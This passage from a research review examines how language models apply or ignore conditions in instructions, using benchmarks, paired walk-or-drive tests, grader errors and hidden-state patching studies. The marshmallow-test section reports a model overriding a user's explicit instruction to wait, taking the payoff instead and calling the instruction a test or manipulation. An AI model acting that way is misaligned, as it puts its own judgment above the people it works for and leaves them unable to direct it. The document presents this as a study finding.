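The effect of position is harder to explain by guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B took the correct branch 71% of the time when it came first and 29% when it came third. Reasoning reduced the gap from 41 points to 24. Unlike the other models, Gemma-4-31B did worst when the correct branch came first.

The researchers suggest that models may tend to choose the first branch. Another possibility is that a model reads down the list and takes the first condition that seems true. If it often mistakes false conditions for true ones, it will make more errors when several false conditions come before the true one. A model that tends to choose the first branch needs to consider all the branches, whereas a model that accepts false conditions needs to check each condition more carefully. Asking the model to judge every condition separately would help show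 which explanation is right.

*Video-IFBench* also has nested instructions, in which a model must follow a tree of conditions to the right task. Gemini 3 Pro reached the right task 64.6% of the time in trees with 2 to 4 levels and 55.6% of the time in trees with 8 to 14. For Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning, the rates were 40.5% and 22.2%.

If each level added an independent chance of error, accuracy would fall much more. A model that succeeds 64.6% of the time with three levels would succeed only about 20% of the time with 11. However, Liu and colleagues measured the deepest path in each tree, and the correct path may be much shorter. A model may also be able to reject a wrong path after finding one false condition on it.

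### Continuing when a condition is false

*MM-CondChain* (March 2026) gives more direct evidence that models accept false conditions. In this test, a model looks at a photo, a chart or a series of phone screens and works through a chain of conditions. It moves on to the next condition if the current one is true, and otherwise has to stop and answer a question attached to that point. The shop's instruction would become such a chain if the assistant had to check for a refund request, a recent purchase and an undamaged box, and give a different reply depending on which check failed first.

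Each of the 975 chains comes in two versions. In the first, all the conditions are true, so the model should reach the final question. The second changes a small detail to make one condition false, so the model should stop at that condition. The table shows how often five models chose the right answer.

| Model | Photos, all true | Photos, one false | Charts, all true | Charts, one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
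| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 13.1% | 86.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 33.7% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 55.3% | 55.5% | 64.5% |

On photos, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B usually got the true chains right and the false ones wrong. A model that never checked a condition would show the same pattern, because it would always go on to the final question. So the two models' high scores on true chains are weak evidence that they checked the conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error and often stopped too early.

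The tendency to continue also depends on the type of image. GPT-5 did far better on true chains than on false ones with photos, but slightly better on false chains with charts. The researchers point out that many chart conditions only require comparing numbers once the model has read them. GPT-5 may therefore accept a condition more readily when it can't see clearly whether the condition holds.

Longer chains and more complicated conditions both lowered scores. The benchmark reports the harmonic mean of a model's scores on true and false chains, which is low if either score is low. For Gemini 3 Flash, this mean fell from 71% on chains of up to two conditions to 47% on chains of up to six. With chain length held constant, it was 65% for simple conditions and 47% for complicated ones. The complicated conditions had more "and"s and "or"s but also mentioned more visual details, so the drop could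 come from difficulty with logic or with visual perception.

The answer key may also contain errors, because the program that checks whether each condition is true or false relies on facts that Gemini 3 Pro extracted from the image. If Gemini misread the image, a model that read it correctly could be marked wrong. This may have helped Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest overall score.

### Long instructions from real applications

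Researchers designed all the instructions above to be difficult, whereas Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected theirs from 50 real applications, including the coding assistant Cursor. They combined each application's standing instructions with about 20 user requests, which GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

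The constraints are sorted by how the instruction presents them. Some are plain statements, some apply only under a condition, and others appear only through examples of good answers. The table gives results for five models in May 2025. The last column shows how often a model met every constraint in an instruction.

| Model | Plain | Conditional | Shown by example | Whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
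| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 80.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 82.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 69.2% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 87.0% | 22.2% |

QwQ-32B scored highest on whole instructions, at 27.2%. All five models did much worse on conditional constraints than on plain ones, possibly because they misjudged the conditions or because the conditional constraints required harder things.

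Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed and tested the models again without the "if" part. For example, "If they bought the item in the last 30 days, approve the refund in under 50 words" would become "Approve the refund in under 50 words." They attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition if the model now succeeded, and to trouble with the action itself if it failed again.

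More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which could account for most of the gap between conditional and plain constraints. If o1-mini had met 30% of the conditional constraints it failed, its success rate would have risen from 37.5% to about 56%, close to its 59.8% on plain constraints.

The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat. Removing the condition also makes the sentence shorter and more prominent, and almost any rewording will turn some failures into successes. Rewording the same constraints while keeping the condition would show how many failures disappear because of rewording alone.

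The benchmark can't detect over-application, because it leaves out constraints whose conditions are false. If the customer bought the kettle in January and the assistant approved the refund anyway, the 30-day rule would not be counted. For many constraints, the benchmark also relies on GPT-4o to judge whether the condition is true. GPT-4o itself met only 35.1% of conditional constraints. As a grader it may make some of the mistakes that the benchmark is meant to measure, although judging a finished answer is usually easier than writing one.

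About a quarter of the instructions contain rules about other rules, such as rules that specify which of two constraints to follow or which has priority. Models generally did worst on rules that told them to follow one particular constraint. Qi and colleagues suggest that the unused constraint confuses the model by contradicting the rule. The same could happen with the shop's assistant when it has to approve a refund but the offer of store credit is still in its instructions.

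### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

As the number of conditions grows, a model becomes less likely to satisfy all of them, even if its mistakes are independent. *Video-IFBench* allows a rough check of whether the success rate falls faster than independent mistakes alone would cause, because it reports how often models met every constraint in instructions without branches, grouped by the number of constraints.

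The predictions below are based on each model's score with one to four constraints. They assume that every further constraint carries the same independent risk of failure and that the three groups average 2.5, 6.5 and 10 constraints.

| Model | 1–4 constraints | 5–8, predicted | 5–8, actual | 9 or more, predicted | 9 or more, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% | 30% | 51.8% | 15% | 46.9% |
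| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 58.2% | 24% | 43.9% | 11% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.7% | 20% | 39.6% | 8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 40.1% | 9% | 11.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38.4% | 8% | 12.9% | 2% | 7.1% |

None of the models falls faster than predicted. The three strongest fall much more slowly, while Qwen3-Omni-30B stays close to the prediction.

The results from *AGENTIF* also suggest that a model's failures on different constraints aren't independent. o1-mini met 59.8% of individual constraints. If its failures were independent, then with 11.9 constraints per instruction it would have followed about 0.2% of instructions perfectly, but it followed 26.9%. Some constraints didn't count because their conditions were false, but even with only five per instruction, the predicted rate would be 8%.

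The likely reason is that failures cluster, as they did in the stock-trading benchmark. A model that misunderstands a video may break several constraints at once. Long lists may also contain a larger share of easy constraints. In *AGENTIF*, the number of constraints also varies between instructions, and a model is more likely to follow a short list perfectly.

Constraints could still make each other harder to follow, as some did in the comparison by Harada and colleagues. Neither benchmark can show this, because neither tests the same constraint both alone and with others.

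The length of an instruction may matter as well as the number of conditions in it. In *AGENTIF*, models perfectly followed almost none of the instructions longer than 6,000 words. Longer instructions also tend to come from more complicated applications, so length itself may not be the cause.

### Mistakes about the facts

A model can choose the wrong branch because it has the facts wrong, and most of these tests count that as a failure to follow the instruction. The four-branch video task requires a model to judge three conditions. A model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time would get all three right in 61% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.5%, so misjudging the video, rather than failing to follow the branching rule, could explain nearly all of its failures.

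Some models also received fewer video frames than others. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini one frame per second but could give GPT-5.4 only 50 frames per video. In a ten-minute video, that is one frame every 12 seconds, so GPT-5.4 could easily miss the event that decided the branch. GPT-5.4 perfectly followed 34.7% of single-task instructions but only 16.9% of those with branches, while Gemini 3 Pro perfectly followed 52.3% and 59.2%, respectively.

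Poor perception is probably not the whole explanation. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 12 points on single-task instructions (from 36.5% to 48.5%) and by 26 points on instructions with branches (from 18.9% to 44.9%). Reasoning probably wouldn't help so much more with branches if poor perception were the only obstacle. However, a reasoning model may also go back over what it saw more carefully, and a branching instruction gives it more details to check.

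A tester could separate errors in judging the conditions from errors in using the answers by first asking the model about each condition on its own, such as whether the customer wants a refund and whether they bought the kettle in the last 30 days. If the model answers both correctly and then offers store credit, it has failed to use the answers. The tester could also put the answers in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to read the email or count the days. Any wrong branches it still chose would then be errors in following the instruction itself.

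## Paired tests that change the condition and watch the decision

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading language models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The user wanted to get a car washed, so the car had to go too, but all four models recommended walking. The company Opper AI then asked 53 models the same question. On a single attempt, 42 recommended walking. Over ten attempts each, only five recommended driving every time.

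A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or just because it tends to recommend driving whenever someone mentions a car. In one experiment in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question 20 times with a long system prompt. It recommended driving six times, but only two of those answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Five other answers mentioned it but didn't recommend driving.

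A paired test adds a second, similar question in which the condition doesn't apply. For example, if the user only wants to collect a gift card from the car wash, walking is fine. A model that considers where the car has to be should change its answer, while one that always says "drive" will get the second question wrong.

### Measuring whether the condition matters

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, score such pairs by their selectivity:

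S = p(applies) − p(removed)

Here p(applies) is how often a model takes the condition-respecting action, such as driving, when the condition applies, and p(removed) is how often it takes the same action after the tester removes the condition. Li and colleagues measured 0.92 and 0.31 for GPT-5.4, so its selectivity, the difference between them, was 0.61.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, a model that always walks scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a model that flips a coin also scores 0 on average.

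GPT-5.4 failed to apply the instruction in 8% of the cases where its condition held and applied it in 31% of the cases where the condition didn't hold. Selectivity is 1 minus both error rates, which here is 1 − 0.08 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model with the two error rates swapped would have the same selectivity, so testers need to report both rates as well.

In 63 of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4's most frequent answer changed correctly when the condition was removed. In 29 it chose the condition-respecting action with and without the condition, and in eight it chose the action that violates the condition both times. A test using only the versions with the condition would have given it full credit for those 29 scenarios, so the 92% overstates how often the condition changed its decision.

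### Distance against the condition

Li and colleagues first studied seven open models on three errands: getting a car washed, buying fuel and replacing a flat tire. The car has to come along on all three, so the distance shouldn't affect the answer. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where it should. They tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 km and calculated a decision score for each:

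s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when the model prefers walking. A model that fully followed the condition would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. For coffee, its score would start positive and fall as the distance grew.

The car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model and errand. The condition lowered the whole curve, so the models switched to driving at shorter distances, though usually still not short enough. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

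| Model | To the car wash | To get coffee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores are natural logarithms of the odds in favor of walking, which were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The condition greatly reduced the odds, but the model still strongly favored walking.

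Only GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly, and it did so in all six phrasings. But its preference for walking weakened with distance for the car wash, as it did for coffee. Its coffee score at 10 metres was only 0.9, so a small downward shift was enough to make the car-wash score negative. So even its correct answers don't show that the condition overrode the distance.

These scores are based on the probability each model assigned to the answer word without first writing out its reasoning. They measure the model's immediate preference, and a model that reasons at length might decide differently.

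### One hundred validated pairs

The team's first large test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts about everyday choices, including 142 scenarios with an unstated condition and 141 rewrites without it. On average, 14 models answered correctly 84% of the time when the condition applied and 74% when it didn't. However, the rewrites changed far more than the condition. In one pair, washing a car before a road trip became collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Paired prompts differed by about ten words on average, so something other than the condition could have changed the answer.

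The researchers then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with much tighter controls. Removing the condition from a scenario changes one fact and alters the length by at most two words, while the goal and the two options stay the same. Five people answered each version. At least four had to agree on the better action, and that action had to differ between the two versions. Two auditors also had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The team started with 141 candidates and excluded some because the condition was debatable, including one that depended on whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool.

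In July 2026, ten models answered every version seven times, each time picking one of two options so that a program could score the answers without a grader. The table shows how often each model chose the action that respected the condition. The "stated" column shows results for a version that adds a clause spelling out the condition.

| Model | Condition applies, unstated | Condition applies, stated | Condition removed | Selectivity |
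|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 100% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 100% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 100% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 99.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 98.6% | 24.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 98.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 |
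| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 97.0% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 96.7% | 39.4% | 0.41 |

All ten models over-applied conditions, at rates from 12% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfect when the condition applied, but ranked fourth on selectivity because it also acted on the condition in 18% of cases where it was absent.

The human raters' over-application rate was 10%, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The human rate is also biased downward, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at most one rater in five disagreed with the majority, so the human rate could not exceed 20%. The evidence that models over-apply more than people is therefore strong for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 but weak for the two DeepSeek models.

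Odd wording could also cause some of the over-application, because a model might respond to a strange question as if there were an unstated reason for asking it. Raters found the versions without the condition less natural, scoring them about 3.3–3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0–4.2 for the versions with it.

Under-application was concentrated in conditions like the car wash's, where an object has to be at the destination. Models respected these 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other type, and GPT-5.4 respected them only 47% of the time. Over-application was between 19% and 28% for every type, which looks more like a general preference for the cautious option than trouble with a particular kind of fact.

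### What changes when the condition is stated

CORE-100 normally leaves its conditions unstated. The stated version adds a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", which gives the condition but not what to do about it.

Stating the condition mainly helped the models that had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout's failures fell from 19.6% to 3.3%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 12.6% to 1.6%. The best models had almost nothing to gain. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, the researchers also tried a clause of similar length and grammar that didn't state the condition. This clause changed no model's score by more than about two points.

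Most under-application in CORE-100 therefore happened because models failed to infer the condition. When the condition was stated in the prompt, every model followed it at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception, since it improved only from 94% to 95%. These are also easy cases, with one condition and two options, and models do much worse on instructions with many conditions.

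CORE-100 can show that stating a condition reduces under-application, but not whether models over-apply the conditions people give them, because none of its versions states a condition that doesn't apply.

### Why some fixes look better than they are

Several researchers have tried to fix the car-wash error with better prompts. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation, task, action and result before answering, and its success rate rose from 0% to 85%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the same kind of prompt worked in all 100 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in at most 30% of trials inside a longer system prompt. Both studies asked only about washing a car, so a prompt that made the model say "drive" to every question would also have scored 100%.

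Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both halves of each CORE-100 pair. The prompts told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 preplanned comparisons showed an improvement in selectivity after correction for multiple comparisons. In that comparison, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. The estimated change in selectivity was negative in six of the 12.

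Testing only cases where a condition applies can hide over-application. Listing the required conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's success rate in those cases, but raised its over-application by 5 percentage points. A fourth prompt, which the researchers analysed separately, told models to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable. It lowered DeepSeek R1's success rate by just 0.3 points when the condition applied, but raised its over-application by 31 points and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

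Averaging the two halves together can also hide problems. On HOB, listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51% to 58%, where an answer counted only if the model got it right ten times out of ten. The prompt was meant to help with scenarios that had a condition, but the score on those fell from 67% to 57%. The overall score rose because the score on scenarios without a condition went from 28% to 58%.

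GPT-5.4 improved on both halves of HOB with this prompt, which conflicts with its CORE-100 result. The two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, so the reason for the conflict is unclear. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, and another might work better.

### Graders that over-apply conditions

The answers in CORE-100 are simple enough for a program to score, but many tests of written answers use a language model as the grader. To find out whether these graders also over-apply conditions, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers that the program had already scored.

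When GPT-5.4 received only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the program every time. The researchers then added a description of the condition, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", even for the versions without that condition. GPT-5.4 still graded the other 360 answers correctly, but it rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions without the condition.

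An error like this could make a good model appear to fail. The models answered 96 of those 120 questions correctly (80%), but the grader's marks would have put the figure below 1%. Because the grader over-applied the condition, the models would have appeared to do so almost every time.

This doesn't directly invalidate HOB, although HOB used a language model as its grader. The grader's instructions listed the condition as "none" for questions where the researchers had removed it. Still, two people who regraded a sample agreed with the grader only 75% and 87% of the time on those questions, compared with at least 89% on the others, so HOB's scores for questions without a condition are less certain.

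The result matters more for AGENTIF, the earlier test built from real applications, because its grader, GPT-4o, often had to judge whether a condition was true. Suppose a shop's rule requires the assistant to approve refunds requested within 30 days of purchase, and a customer asks for one after two months. The assistant is right not to approve it, but a grader that wrongly treats the rule as active will record a failure.

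That could also affect the experiment in which AGENTIF's researchers deleted the "if" part of failed instructions. The assistant, now told simply to approve the refund, would do so and pass, and the researchers would conclude that it had originally failed because it misjudged the condition. Some of the more than 30% of failures that disappeared may therefore have been grading errors. The share is probably small, because GPT-4o was given both the condition and the required action, whereas the notes in Li's experiment described a condition that no longer existed. Benchmarks scored by programs, including the stock-trading and business problems, don't have this weakness.

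### Stated instructions that oppose the payoff

Stated conditions can also produce both errors. No study tests for both as cleanly as CORE-100 does for unstated conditions, but several come close, and each changes something different.

In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models instructions that conflicted with a higher reward. The models played a version of the marshmallow test, choosing "take" or "wait" over 15 rounds. In the first probe, taking earns one marshmallow and waiting until the end earns two, but the user tells the model to take. In the second, taking earns one marshmallow for each remaining round, up to 15, and waiting earns three, but the user tells the model to wait. Each model played each probe 20 times in April 2026.

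| How a model might decide | Told to take, waiting pays more | Told to wait, taking pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | Take | Wait |
| Follow the payoff | Wait | Take |
| Always wait | Wait | Wait |
| Always take | Take | Take |

Seven models mostly followed the instruction in both probes, complying in 268 of 280 trials. In 265 of those, their first explanation mentioned the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly followed the payoff instead. Claude Opus 4.6 took the marshmallow in 19 of the 20 trials in which the user told it to wait. In 11 of them, it described the instruction as a test or an attempt at manipulation, so it had clearly read the condition but under-applied it.

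A low score can also come from a misunderstanding. In 13 trials of the second probe, Qwen3-30B-A3B waited through 14 rounds, then took the marshmallow in the last round while explaining that it had waited as instructed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every trial of both probes, but the results don't show why, because Bühler and colleagues changed the payoffs along with the instruction. They interpret the waiting as the most desirable result, because a user could stop these models but couldn't talk them into a bad deal. A model that always waits would produce the same results, and its selectivity would be zero, since it would wait as often when told to take as when told to wait.

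If Claude Opus 4.7 took the marshmallows in a version of the second probe without any instruction, the instruction to wait must have been affecting its choice in the original. That result seems fairly likely, given that Claude Opus 4.6 followed the payoffs in nearly every trial, but it needs testing.

### Changing the words of the instruction

*One Word, Different Action*, the robot test from September 2026, keeps the situation fixed and changes the instruction. It gives four text-only models written descriptions of 85 situations recorded with a real robot. Some edits only rephrase the instruction, so the correct action stays the same. Others change what the robot should do, as when swapping "before" and "after" reverses the order of two actions. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right.

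GLM-5 passed 96% of the rephrased pairs but 84% of the pairs in which the action should change. The other three models showed the same pattern, with Qwen2.5-7B lowest at 66% and 47%. A model that ignored the changed word would pass the rephrased pairs and fail the others, so under-application could explain the gap. But some of the changed instructions may have been harder. The instructions have no "if" parts that turn out to be false, so they can't reveal over-application.

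*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) had five older open models decide whether cases complied with rules on subjects such as data protection and finance. The four general-purpose models were right 90–92% of the time. When the researchers deleted the rule, only 5–8% of these models' verdicts changed. The models could evidently reach most of the correct verdicts from the case description alone, so their accuracy is weak evidence that they used the rule.

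Changing "must" to "must not" reversed the rules but altered only 6–14% of the verdicts, fewer than it should have. This suggests that the models relied on prior knowledge of such cases rather than the wording of the rules. However, the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so it may sometimes have left out the reversed words. Sadhu and colleagues also didn't determine which verdicts the reversed rules required.

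The models did use the rule in some cases. The researchers selected the cases in which deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73–100% of these verdicts. The rate is high partly because the selected verdicts already depended on having the rule.

### Stated conditions applied too widely

Studies of stated personal preferences provide evidence of over-application. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) stored preferences such as jokes, emojis or bold text in an assistant's memory, then had the assistant write formal messages to people such as a tax officer or a lender. Human annotators had already decided which preferences suited which messages, so the language model used as a grader only had to check whether each preference appeared.

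GPT-5.2 used 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro used 89% and 86%, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Turning on reasoning in two other models raised both rates, reducing under-application but increasing over-application.

A prompt helped much more here than in CORE-100. When Yoon and colleagues told the models to leave out preferences that didn't suit the task, Gemini 3 Pro's use of unsuitable preferences fell from 86% to 13%, while its use of suitable ones fell by only 4 points. Much of its over-application may therefore have come from treating a bare note in its memory, such as "prefers jokes", as a rule without exceptions, which is one way to read it. The comparison isn't strictly paired, though, because it often used different preferences for the suitable and unsuitable cases.

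*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the user's preference and request the same within each pair and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in one version, but has only enough credit for coffee from an urn in the other. The paper has 1,227 such pairs and tests eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

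When the models chose from four prepared replies, seven of the eight had a selectivity between 0.51 and 0.65, and Grok 4.6 had a selectivity of 0.18. When they wrote their own answers, each of the eight used the preference in both situations in most of the scored pairs, from 71% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere later.

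That advice isn't absurd, and a preference is less binding than a budget. The researchers also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which might sometimes be the most helpful reply. These choices make it harder to interpret the written scores as error rates.

But recognizing the exception was only part of the models' difficulty. When a model had picked the right reply in both situations of a pair, it still used the preference in both of its own answers 72–92% of the time. A stricter prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 71% to 54%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepared replies help because they include the option of setting the preference aside. When writing its own answer, a model has to come up with that option itself, and may instead look for a way to satisfy the preference.

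## Evidence from inside the model

Paired tests can show that a condition failed to change a model's decision, but not where the process went wrong. When the shop's assistant wrongly offers store credit, for example, the email doesn't show whether the assistant misjudged the date or took the wrong branch. Researchers can examine the calculations behind an open model's answer and look for its judgement of whether the condition was met.

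### Hidden states, probes and patching

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The model has a series of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer updates every token's list, partly using information from other tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts methods for studying hidden states to non-experts and divides the methods into those that read the states and those that change them.

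A linear probe can be trained to detect from a model's hidden state whether a condition is true. A researcher collects hidden states from many prompts and labels each one "true" or "false". A simple program then learns a weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted total is high for "true" and low for "false". These weights define a direction, and moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's confidence that the condition is true. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts.

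A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence if a simple baseline does nearly as well. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), the best probe was 83.8% accurate at predicting which ingredients a model would avoid in a dish, but a baseline that used only how often the model avoided each ingredient scored 77.4%. Even an excellent probe shows only that a hidden state contains information, which the model may never use.

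Activation patching tests whether information in a model's hidden state affects its answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the same layer of the other, and lets that run continue. If the answer changes, the copied state contained information that affects the decision.

### Following a rule about dogs and cats

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, August 2026) uses patching to study how models follow a branching rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The model receives the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and answers with one word.

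To follow the rule, a model has to judge whether the condition is true and then choose the matching word. The two steps are hard to tell apart because "true" always goes with "dog", so the researchers wrote a second version with the labels swapped, in which numbers greater than 5 give "cat" and the rest give "dog".

Suppose the model is working on the original rule with the number 7, so its answer should be "dog". The researchers copy in the last token's hidden state from another prompt. The result depends on what that state carries:

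| Source of the copied state | Condition there | Answer there | New answer if the state carries the truth value | New answer if it carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped labels, number 7 | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped labels, number 3 | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The last row is the most revealing because both prompts lead to "dog" on their own. If copying the state produces "cat", the model must have combined "false" from one prompt with the original rule in the other, rather than copying the answer.

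When the researchers copied states in layers 20 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the prompt in the last row changed the answer 97–100% of the time and the prompt in the middle row never did. When they copied states at layer 23, the last-row prompt had no effect and the middle-row prompt changed the answer 99% of the time. By that layer, the model had evidently moved from the truth value to the answer word.

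The researchers also copied the hidden state at the number's position instead of at the last token. This had the most effect in layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. The model seems to evaluate the number where it appears in the prompt, move the result to the last token, and then choose a word.

They repeated the main test with three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B) in six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala. In 17 of the 18 combinations, a band of middle layers met the standard, set in advance, for carrying the truth value. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the prompt in the last row changed the answer 57% of the time, just short of the required 60%.

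That failure probably comes from how the researchers chose the layer to score. They used the layer where the prompt in the first row had the most effect, but that prompt changes both the truth value and the answer word, so it works in either stage. In Qwen3-8B it worked at least 95% of the time from layer 23 onwards, and differences of one test item decided which layer they scored. Tamil also passed at the layer where the truth value was clearest.

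In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers also found the band with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and with more realistic answer words, such as "block" and "allow". They also found it when the rule had three possible answers instead of two.

Swapping the labels doesn't show, however, whether the copied state carries the truth value or the number. If it carried the number 3 instead of "false", the original rule would still give "cat". The researchers argue against the number partly because changing the state along a learned "truth" direction moved the model's preference 67% of the way to the other answer, compared with 3% for a random direction. But that direction was learned from numbers above and below 5, so it might partly represent size. A stronger argument, at least for Gemma-3-4B, is that the answer word appears in the next layer, which leaves little room for comparing the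 number with 5.

The researchers acknowledge that copying a state between rules with different thresholds would show whether it carries "true" or the number itself, but they didn't try it. For example, they could take the state from a prompt where 4 makes "greater than 3" true and copy it into a prompt that asks whether 2 is greater than 5, where the answer should be "cat". If the state carries "true", the answer will change to "dog", but if it carries the number 4, the answer will stay "cat", since 4 is not greater than 5.

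### Why the answer-choosing direction fails on new words

The researchers then looked for a general mechanism that turns a truth value into an answer, such as an internal signal that means "give the first answer", whatever the words are. They trained a program to find a small part of the hidden state that would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat" when copied from another prompt.

In all three models, copying this part switched the answer on all 32 new test prompts. But when the researchers used the same part with a rule about "fox" and "owl", it worked at most 1.3% of the time.

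The check with new words matters because any direction that makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely will pass a test that uses only those two words, even if it has nothing to do with following a rule. Without the second pair of words, the researchers would have seemed to have perfect evidence of a general mechanism for choosing answers in all three models.

In Gemma-3-4B, the direction learned from English prompts also worked at least 97% of the time when the rule was translated into Tamil or Chinese but the answers stayed as the English words "dog" and "cat". The direction therefore depends on the answer words, not on the language of the rule.

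One pair of words may have been too little to learn a general signal from, so the researchers trained a direction on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together in Gemma-3-4B. This direction worked perfectly on both pairs but at most about 1% of the time on "fox/owl". It worked up to 46% of the time on "flag/approve", probably because those words resemble "block/allow".

These results don't rule out a general mechanism, because in this test the researchers searched only one layer per model, and only for signals made of up to eight directions. The results do suggest that editing the answer stage is a fragile way to control a model. An edit that makes a model "refuse" in several languages might stop working if the instruction says "decline" instead.

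The finding about truth values has limits too. The three models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A model might be able to work out the rule from the eight worked examples without reading it, so the experiment may partly test learning from examples. The researchers kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, and every model followed the rule at least 92% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how small models succeed at an easy rule, but it doesn't explain why larger models fail at harder ones.

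The same method could help explain failures, though. A researcher could take an instruction that a model often gets wrong and examine the middle layers when it takes the wrong branch. The truth value represented in those layers would show whether the model evaluated the condition incorrectly or made the mistake later.

### Can a model know a constraint and not use it?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that this second kind of mistake explains why models overlook unstated constraints, such as needing the car at the car wash. They studied 100 everyday scenarios, each with a version where the constraint applies and one where it doesn't. They conclude that the model represents the constraint internally but this information doesn't affect its decision, so the problem is "routing" and not knowledge.

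A probe trained on the last token's hidden state could usually tell which version of a scenario the model had read. On scenarios left out of its training, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing.

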